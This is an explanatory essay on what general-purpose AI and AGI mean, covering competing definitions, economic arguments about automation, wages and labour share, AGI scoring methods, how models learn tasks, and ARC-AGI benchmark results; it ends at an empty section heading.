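# General-purpose AI: systems that could learn any human task, and what they would do to the economy

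## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), in the strong sense of the term, is a hypothetical computer system that could do any work people do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has done much to give the term this meaning, defined it in *If We Succeed* (2022) as AI that is "capable of quickly learning to perform at a high level" any task that people, or groups of people, can do well. Russell and others expect such systems to affect every part of the economy and to outdo people at many tasks, because computers work faster, have more memory and take in more data. Other writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ over which tasks count.

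In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, an interview from the same year, Russell describes a system that can either do a task already or learn it very quickly. Suppose a town introduces a new kind of building permit next year. No existing software covers the new rules, and a person would have to study them. A general-purpose system in Russell's sense would study them too, and probably finish sooner. His definition therefore includes work that nobody has invented yet. In the past, workers have often moved into new kinds of work that machines could not do, and a general-purpose system threatens that option.

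Engineers also use "general-purpose AI" in a weaker sense. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any AI that can perform a variety of tasks, which today's leading chatbots can. They contrast it with narrow AI, which does one thing, such as playing chess. They also distinguish models from systems. A model, such as GPT-5, is the core program that turns inputs into outputs. A system, such as ChatGPT, is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, like a chat window and web access.

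Developers train a model rather than writing its skills by hand. They feed it examples and repeatedly adjust the strengths of the connections inside it so that it makes fewer mistakes. Training takes a great deal of computing resources, which the field calls compute, and running the finished model takes additional compute. The first round of training for a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

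### A building firm and its tasks

Economists who study automation, the use of machines for work that people did before, usually start from tasks rather than jobs. A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In a six-person firm that builds house extensions, for example, the owner's job is to design the extensions, estimate their cost and meet clients. An office manager gets the permits, three bricklayers build the walls and an electrician does the wiring.

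A program that prices an extension from the drawings would automate one of the owner's tasks, but the owner would still have a job, probably with more client meetings. In the simplest models of automation, such as the one in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), each task goes to workers or machines, whichever are more efficient at it. A job disappears only when machines do so many of its tasks that nobody will pay a person to do the rest.

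Because Russell's definition includes what groups of people do well, it also covers running the firm, including winning work, ordering materials and scheduling the electrician. Russell expects that a project would no longer need layers of specialist contractors and subcontractors, since every copy of the system would have the same knowledge and skills. Copies would differ only in their bodies, for example legged robots for construction and flying ones for inspections.

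### The argument in five steps

Nobody has to accept the claim about the economy whole. It breaks into five steps, and any of them could fail even if the earlier ones hold:

1. People can build a system that fits Russell's definition.
2. Because it runs on computers, it exceeds people at many tasks.
3. It does most tasks more cheaply than people do.
4. Every industry consists of tasks, so firms everywhere use it in place of workers.
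5. Output, wages and the ownership of income change across the whole economy.

There is good reason to accept the first step, that such a system is possible. The human brain is a physical object, and Russell asks what evidence could possibly show that no other arrangement of atoms can outperform it. This argument doesn't help predict when the system will be built. Russell quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who guessed in 1977 that it would take anywhere from five to 500 years. As late as 2023, in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough and thought several breakthroughs were missing, among them a consistent internal picture of the world and a way to plan over long periods.

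Some of that testimony is now out of date. Russell complained that language models could not deliberate at length before answering, but Bengio and colleagues describe newer systems that work through intermediate steps before they reply. They report that such systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The first step now looks easier than it did when Russell wrote, though solving olympiad problems is still some way from doing any task people can do.

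On the second step, Russell does not expect machines to overtake people on a single day, because their abilities are too uneven. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program has the opposite strengths. By the time one system had become competent at everything, it would already be far ahead of people at tasks that depend on speed, memory or taking in data. This assumes that these hardware advantages reliably produce better work, but Russell's own research group found that Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an odd but legal style. An estimating program might likewise beat any builder on ordinary houses but go badly wrong on a sloping plot with an old well under it.

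### What the work costs and who buys it

The step about cost is the easiest to miss, partly because of how Russell words it. In the testimony, Russell says that general-purpose AI would "by definition" do everything people can do at much lower cost. The earlier 2022 definition does not mention cost, so the claim that AI would do the work more cheaply needs an argument.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, keeps the two ideas apart. In Restrepo's model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

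X = L + Q/α

where L is the work that people do, Q is the compute that goes into the task, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no quantity of computing will do the job. AGI has arrived, on Restrepo's definition, once α is finite for every kind of valuable work. But a finite number can be very large. A firm that cares only about cost will automate a task when α multiplied by the price of compute comes to less than the wage.

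To illustrate the difference, suppose a unit of compute costs $2. If an estimate takes five units, the compute costs $10, compared with perhaps $100 for an afternoon of the owner's time, so the firm automates its estimates. If wiring a room takes 400 units, the compute costs $800, compared with $300 for the electrician, so the electrician keeps the work even though a machine could do it.

There is some reason to expect that pattern, with desk work automated first. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a short reply to Restrepo, draws on the observation that skills people find easy, such as gripping and walking, tend to be hard for machines. It estimates that reasoning in language needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second, and skilled movement in real time 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. The gap could be anywhere from a hundredfold to ten-millionfold, so the figures support a claim about the order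 of these changes much better than a forecast of when they will happen. If the figures are even roughly right, the bricklayers' and electrician's jobs are safer for now than the estimator's.

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian 2025), another reply to Restrepo, argues that many tasks would today cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. It cites a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades at tasks the software could already do, even if its cost halved every year. That study covers one technology, and a system that learned every task could spread its development cost over all of them. Still, it shows that automating a task can be possible long before it is worth paying for.

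Even if the machine is cheaper, firms still have to use it. The argument assumes that they will choose the cheaper option and that laws and customers will let them. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) likewise distinguishes the share of tasks that AGI could take over from the share that firms actually hand to it, after considering profit and the difficulty of changing how they work. In the building firm, the difficulty might be a rule that a licensed electrician must sign off the wiring. Russell forecasts that many traditional jobs would disappear quickly, but he makes an exception where laws reserve certain roles for people.

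Client meetings raise a different problem, since some customers may want to deal with a person. Russell told the World Economic Forum that people will keep an advantage in work that draws on knowing what a human life is like. Restrepo doubts that this protects much work, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine as skilled as the world's best were available at any hour. Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of sport, where audiences pay to see humans struggle. That argument applies less to the builder's client, who wants the extension and meets the builder in order to get it, so Restrepo's view seems the better guide to client meetings.

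### Why a loom did not do this

Narrow machines, which can each do only one thing, have been replacing workers for centuries without putting most people out of work, because each affects only one trade. The chess program Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it had no effect on jobs in construction.

Jobs can grow even in a trade where machines take over most of the work. During the 19th century the power loom removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew, as the economist James Bessen recounts in an article for the IMF (2015). Each yard took only a fiftieth of the labour, so factories had to sell more than fifty times as much cloth to need more weavers. They did, because the savings in labour made cloth cheaper and people bought far more of it. (The count excludes people who wove by hand at home, many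 of whom were ruined by the new looms.) Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) traces the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries and finds that automation first added jobs in each, then cut them once customers had about as much as they wanted.

Workers who lose their place in one trade can look for work in another, though the move may be slow and painful. Russell gives the standard explanation of why this works. A machine that does something more cheaply makes society richer, and the extra wealth raises demand for everything that machines cannot yet do. A weaver's grandchild, for example, becomes a clerk or an electrician.

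A general-purpose system in the strong sense would make that escape harder. The machine that replaces the building firm's estimator can also learn the work of the insurance office and the travel agency, along with any new occupation the extra wealth creates. Russell illustrates this with a thought experiment in which every worker has a twin who works for free. People would be left with work where the machine costs too much, or where customers or the law require a human being.

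### Output, wages and ownership

The last step concerns a country's total output, which economists measure by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services the country produces in a year. Machines that could do most work cheaply, with as many copies as there were chips to run them, would raise GDP. Russell estimates that world GDP could rise about tenfold. This step assumes that nothing else runs short. Russell concedes that AI cannot create land or raw materials, and he expects competition for both to grow. The building firm, for example, might halve its labour costs but find that the price of a plot had doubled.

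The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, rather than to the owners of machines, land and firms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it was 53.0% in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure covers businesses outside farming, which make up about three quarters of GDP. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, counts the whole economy and finds that 50.4 cents of each dollar of income in the second quarter went to employees in wages and benefits. It warns against treating all the rest as income from capital. For example, a small building firm's profit may be partly payment for the owner's own work.

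A falling labour share does not have to mean falling wages. Say the building firm takes in $1 million a year after materials and pays 60% of it to its six workers, or $100,000 each. If new machines double the income and the workers' share drops to 50%, each gets about $167,000. If the share drops to 20%, each gets about $67,000. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, think recent history fits the first case, where wages rise as the labour share falls. They estimate that the decline in the labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

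Restrepo argues that if compute keeps growing without bound, the labour share heads towards zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers, yet people still earn wages that are higher on average than before AGI. Thompson and colleagues are much less certain about this outcome for wages. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert tasks in a job, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is shared.

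## How general-purpose AI is defined

Each of those five steps depends on what counts as general-purpose AI, and people have used the term to mean very different things. The ambition behind Russell's definition is almost as old as the computer. In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said that machines could already think, learn and create. They expected such machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

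*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post, reprints much of the lecture, a good part of which is about management. Computers of the time could solve what Simon and Newell called well-structured problems, which someone can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. That made them more useful to a factory's scheduling clerk than to its vice-president. The lecture gives the example of an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words rather than numbers. Simon and Newell believed they had begun to program computers for this kind of problem too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often find a solution but don't guarantee one.

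Their best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver of 1959. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) partly traces the notion of "general-purpose" AI to this program. It relied on means-ends analysis, which *This Could Be Important* lists, in *Allen Newell*, among human habits of thought. The program compared the present situation with the goal and looked for a step that would narrow the gap. If that step was not yet possible, making it possible became a smaller goal. Similarly, a builder who needs a permit to start on the walls, and drawings to get the permit, begins with the drawings.

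A programmer still had to describe each new problem to the machine as a set of possible states and permitted moves, and the project eventually failed. According to Raji and colleagues, people at the time mostly blamed the engineering. Few doubted that a general problem solver was a sensible goal, so it survived.

In 1957, Simon and Newell also made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a computer would be world chess champion, which took 40 years. Conversable Economist suggests that experts may get so excited by advances in their field that they understate its difficulties, but adds that overoptimism in 1957 does not prove today's optimists wrong.

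The goal has since had several names. Mark Gubrud offered an early definition of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Russell told the World Economic Forum that "general purpose AI" seemed a little less threatening than "superintelligent AI", and in McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI* he called AGI "a little bit of a marketing term", although it came from academics. The goal is much the same as in 1957, except that Russell puts more weight on learning. Simon and Newell spoke of problems people had already applied their minds to, whereas Russell's definition includes tasks nobody has met yet.

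### How the term got its weaker sense

Few people used the term "general-purpose AI" before the European Union began writing its AI Act, according to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023). The first draft of the law, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A program that screens job applicants has an obvious purpose, so a regulator can judge its risk. A chatbot that can write a poem or a contract does not fit that scheme because it has no single purpose, so lawmakers needed a term for it.

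A draft from December 2022 covered any system meant for "generally applicable functions" such as translation or recognising images. Uuk and colleagues thought this might include even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey of European start-ups in which 45% of firms said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13% were not sure.

The Act's final wording is narrower but still contains no number. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2026). The Act's typical example is a model trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict hidden parts of the data, such as missing words, without a person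 labelling the answers.

A later European Commission guideline treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in total and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need a little over three years to reach that total, and a thousand such chips would need about 28 hours.

Wang and colleagues object to rules based on how much computation went into training a model. They argue that this total is a poor guide to harm, though regulators like it because it is easy to define and measure. The same model might write children's stories, draft legal documents and help choose tenants, and the dangers of each use have little to do with the number of operations used in training.

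The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, uses a similarly loose definition. Its first edition (Bengio, 2025) counts a model as general-purpose even if someone has to adapt it before it can do many tasks. A model still counts after a developer has adapted it to a narrower job, and so does any system that contains such a model. The tasks can all lie within one field, so the report lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, as an example.

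Bengio and colleagues still classed AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI in 2026, along with three other biological models, reasoning that researchers can adapt a protein structure predictor to other tasks, such as finding where small molecules will bind or designing new peptides. A biochemist would consider these different tasks, but to anyone else AlphaFold 3 looks specialized. It could not, for example, work out how many bricks a builder should order. Bengio warned in 2025 against confusing general-purpose AI in this sense with AGI. That warning is easy to overlook because Russell uses "general-purpose AI" to mean AGI.

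### What the strong definitions require

Definitions of the strong sense also differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) sets several levels instead of a single threshold. At the "Competent" level, a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, and higher levels require it to beat 90%, 99% and finally all skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Restrepo's definition (see the previous section) requires only that a finite amount of compute could do every kind of valuable work.

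| Definition | Physical work too? | Whom must it match? | Able now, or able to learn? | Must it be affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Yes in the essay, no in the interview | People or groups who do the task well | Able to learn quickly | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, where it has economic value | Humans, not further specified | Able now | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | No | Skilled adults, by percentile | Able now, with learning new skills among the tasks | No |
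| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | One well-educated adult | Able now, with learning among the tests | No |
| Restrepo | Yes | Human workers | Able, given enough compute | No |

Russell's statements differ on whether general-purpose AI includes physical work. Speaking to the World Economic Forum, he limited the term to tasks that people do "with their intellects", but his essay *If We Succeed*, published the same year, sets no such limit and has robots doing surgery and building bridges. In the six-person building firm, a system that did only intellectual work could replace the office manager and do much of the owner's job, while the three bricklayers and the electrician carried on as before.

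Who the system is compared with matters just as much. A program could price a house extension better than the median adult, who has never priced one, and still be useless to a builder with 20 years' experience. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how and the pooled knowledge of all educated people. Russell includes both, because his definition counts what groups can do as well as individuals. No human comes close to meeting it, since nobody could quickly learn to do well everything that some person or organisation does well.

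OpenAI defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at work, so a system that had stopped learning could qualify. If enough new occupations then appeared, the system might no longer count as AGI, even though it hadn't changed. Russell's definition rules this out by requiring the system to learn quickly.

No row of the table includes cost. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. This is the relevant concept for arguments about jobs, and it is much more demanding than AGI as they define it.

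Small differences in wording can also move forecasts by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an expert survey that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Respondents gave even odds of full automation of labour by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do all the tasks could presumably do all the jobs. Much of the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how the questions were asked, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

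Some people have tried to define AGI by money alone. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) points out that, by a financial measure, the software that places Google's advertisements would probably be more "general" than any language model.

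### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues went further than the others by turning their definition into a test. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | A typical test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
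|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
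| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that came up earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, or repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
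| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is made up of narrower ones. The ten points for reasoning, for example, consist of two for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind examples), two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding others, half marks for induction and nothing for adapting. The exam has no fixed questions, so anyone can write new ones that fit the descriptions. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two examiners may well give the same model different scores.

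GPT-5 scored zero for keeping new information after a conversation ends. Developers work around this by giving the model long stretches of text, such as a company's entire software, each time they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a contortion that hides a weakness, and in 2025 they doubted that it would work for projects that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, an office manager who forgot every client overnight could get by on good notes for a while, but rereading them would take longer each morning.

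A simple total can hide such a gap, since high marks in mathematics make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the way the scores are combined. The formula is a generalised mean,

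M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root), and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Take a system with only two abilities, at 90 and 10. Its ordinary average is 50, its geometric mean 30 and its harmonic mean 18.

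Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the total in the table.) GPT-5's new score is closer to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Fourati takes this as support, but percentages from two different tests can easily agree by accident.

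The objection to averaging is sound, but the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores at or near zero. A single zero would make the whole figure zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31% from the same scores. Fourati also simulates a case in which GPT-5's score for memory storage rises from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average gains three points, while the geometric mean rises to about 55%.

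Neither total is much help to a firm deciding which tasks to automate. Pricing an extension from drawings takes reading, arithmetic and some ability to interpret images, and a program that does these well can do the job even if it can't repeat a rhythm. Running a six-month project also takes memory, and the program's weakest ability probably does limit how well it can do that job.

### One model, three verdicts

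GPT-5 is a convenient test case because so many people have measured it, although OpenAI has since released stronger models. It is clearly general-purpose in the weak sense, and Bengio and colleagues use it as an example. It is not AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which it scored 57 out of 100. Exam results cannot show whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. That would take evidence from workplaces that the model outperforms people at most paid work.

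Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with a claim enthusiasts often make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based purely on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological testing, on the efficiency of learning new skills, or on a series of levels like Google DeepMind's, where leading language models were at the "Emerging" level, below "Competent". The claim could not be judged under economic definitions because evidence about workers losing tasks to machines was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so another researcher might sort them differently. Still, the exercise explains how people who agree on what a system does can disagree about whether it is AGI.

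### Can anyone measure generality?

Some critics think the problem goes beyond wording, because intelligence is not one quantity that a machine can have more or less of. Russell agrees, and calls a single scale "completely inapplicable" to AI. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, so a single score summarizes a person's abilities fairly well. But it describes GPT-5 poorly, because the model gets full marks in mathematics and none for memory.

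This is a good objection to the AGI score but a weak one to Russell's definition, which uses no scale. It requires high performance at every task that people do well, and one can check each task separately without adding up the results. A single scale may also be good enough for comparing AI models with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which the abilities of various AI systems correlated closely with the compute used in their initial training. A model can be better than its predecessor at nearly everything and still have a pattern of strengths very unlike a person's.

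General-purpose AI is hard to define partly because how general a system is depends on how one counts tasks. Uuk and colleagues considered calling a system general-purpose if it could do enough of the tasks on an official list. O*NET, an American database of occupations, could supply a list of 19,500 tasks or one of 300 broader activities. The longer list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a language model that translates messages on a social network. One could describe its use as social media, as translation, or as predicting the next fragment of text, and the model looks less general with each successive description.

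The choice of how to divide work into tasks can reverse a result. Say the building firm lists four tasks: estimates, permits, invoices and wiring. A program that does the first three can do 75% of the tasks. If the electrician then splits wiring into 12 tasks, one for each kind of circuit and fitting, the same program can do 3 of 15, or 20%.

One remedy is to weight tasks by what the firm pays for them. The wage bill for wiring stays the same however finely the electrician divides the work, so a definition based on the value of work, like OpenAI's, largely avoids the problem. Russell's definition also avoids it, because a system that can do every task qualifies whether the list has 300 entries or 19,500, provided that it can also combine small tasks into large ones. The objection is therefore strongest against the weak sense, where lawyers have to decide how many tasks make a "wide range".

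Another approach is to define general-purpose AI by its abilities rather than by the number of tasks it can do. Uuk and colleagues suggest asking how readily a system adapts to a new task with few or no examples. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, describe a framework by Burden and colleagues that classifies models by four groups of abilities, including comprehension and logical reasoning. But an examiner still has to test those abilities with particular questions, and Raji and colleagues argue that no finite set of questions can represent ability in general. They compare such sets to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

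In 2021, Raji and colleagues complained in particular that researchers chose test tasks for convenience, without a theory of mental ability. Hendrycks and colleagues have partly answered that complaint by basing their exam on a theory. That theory describes how people differ from one another, so it could miss something that every adult can do but some machines cannot. A high score on the exam would be good evidence of broad ability, but it would not prove that the system could learn any task.

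### Mixing up the two senses

"General-purpose AI" means something different in Russell's work than in European law. Russell would defend the claim that general-purpose AI, in the sense of systems that could learn any human task, will make most traditional jobs disappear. Under European law, the term also covers a product already on sale for $20 a month. If a newspaper article used the term in both senses without distinguishing them, readers would conclude that the $20 product is about to take their jobs, which does not follow from Russell's claim.

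Russell's reasoning about work assumes that the machine learns new occupations as fast as displaced workers can, and that every copy has all the skills a project needs. The weak sense leaves out both features, so AlphaFold 3 meets the 2025 and 2026 definitions of general-purpose AI without having either. GPT-5 comes much closer, but when the town introduces its new building permit, someone has to give GPT-5 the rules in each new conversation or build a system that does so.

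People also make this mistake in the other direction. If a chatbot gives a builder bad advice about wiring, or firms that buy one see little change in their profits, that is evidence about the chatbot, but it does not refute a claim about systems that could learn any human task. A product can also harm employment without meeting any definition of AGI. For example, a program that prices house extensions well and cheaply can take over that task.

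## How one system learns many tasks

A program that prices house extensions could be a general model not designed for builders. It can learn to estimate prices from the text it first trained on, from further training on examples or rewards, from what the user types in, or by using tools. These methods differ in what they change inside the model and how long the change lasts.

### Predicting what comes next

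Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's connection strengths, called weights, so that the word that really came next becomes more likely. The usual measure of error is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 90% gives 0.1. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model goes through billions or trillions of examples at this stage, which can include pictures and sound as well as text.

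Predicting text well takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. Suppose a builder's quotation lists 6,000 bricks at $0.80 each, and the next item is the total. A model that can multiply will predict $4,800, while one that has learned only builders' phrasing will have to guess. The model uses the same weights to predict recipes, contracts and physics lectures, so training favours patterns that help with many subjects.

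After pre-training, the model could finish a half-written estimate convincingly. It would probably make up the prices, though, because it has learned what estimates look like but not what this firm pays for bricks.

### Demonstrations and rewards

The next stage, post-training, changes the weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model worked examples of the task, such as drawings paired with finished estimates, and train it to produce similar answers. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than pre-training because the model has already learned about walls and arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, all generated by a stronger model. Even that is a lot for a small business. If the building firm writes 40 estimates a year, it would need 25 years to produce that many.

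Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of example answers. The system tries a task, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. A model that estimates the price of a job could earn more reward the closer its estimate came to the final bill. Since nobody has to show it how to make the estimate, it may find a method that the firm's owner never used.

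Developers have used this kind of training to make models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Breaking a problem into parts and checking each one also helps with many problems the model never practised on. A model that learned to do this in algebra can list the parts of a house extension and price each one.

### Learning at the time of use

A user can also teach a finished model without changing its weights. The user might paste in a price list, three old estimates and the drawings for a new job, then ask for a fourth estimate in the same style. Each word the model produces depends on all the text before it, so the examples influence the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, and showed in 2020 that large language models could do it for a broad range of tasks. Teaching a model this way takes minutes, but the effect doesn't last unless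 another program saves the material and supplies it again.

An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. To prepare the estimate, an agent could look up today's brick prices, run the sums in a spreadsheet, write to the electrician for a quotation and save notes for next time. Web browsers and programming languages already serve almost every kind of office work, so a model that can use them doesn't need a purpose-built estimating program.

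### How quickly is "quickly"?

Russell's definition requires a system to learn new tasks quickly, and high scores on familiar tasks don't show that it can. The AI researcher François Chollet made this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enormous amounts of training data, without making the system better at learning other tasks. Chollet's example is a program with a table of video-game situations and the right move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the closest stored one and copies the move. With enough entries it could beat any player, but it would be unable to play a different game.

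Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to price extensions equally well, one from ten old estimates and the other from 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses rules with several steps, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original.

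The current version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many moves a system makes with how many people needed on their first attempt, so a system that tries everything at random does badly. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

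| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score with only its own notes | Score with its earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

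Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the March and July scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newest scores, which the foundation released on December 4, are in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Faisal also reports that the top competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%.

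The two columns of scores differ in the software around the model. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other set-up also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that those two changes alone tripled GPT-5.6's scores. A weak score may therefore reflect poor record-keeping as much as slow learning.

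The foundation also made the human baseline easier to match by basing it on more typical play instead of the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the switch. This change can't account for much of the rise, because GPT-5.5 still scored under 1% after it.

A more serious worry is that developers have produced the skill by training on large amounts of data, as Chollet warned. The foundation believes this happened with the two older tests. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard numbering of colours, which nobody had given it. Developers could likewise create thousands of practice games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. But there is also good evidence of learning during the test itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on one graphics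 card with no internet access. It did no training on the test games and worked out each one by experiment, recording confirmed rules and rejected guesses in its own files.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So a leading model can need less experience than a person within a single game.

Before the game starts, however, the system has needed far more text than a person. Russell noted in 2022 that language systems processed thousands of times more text than anyone has ever read. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 550 million words in 50 years, and a thousand times that is 550 billion. People are born with some advantages, such as a sense of objects and space, but none that would make up for such a large difference in reading.

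The developer has already done the training, so the building firm only has to supply the extra examples the model needs for its task. Three may be enough for a common sort of estimate. The firm may have to supply many more for work that hardly anyone has written about, such as repairing an unusual local type of wall, because the model has less to build on.

### Learning on the job

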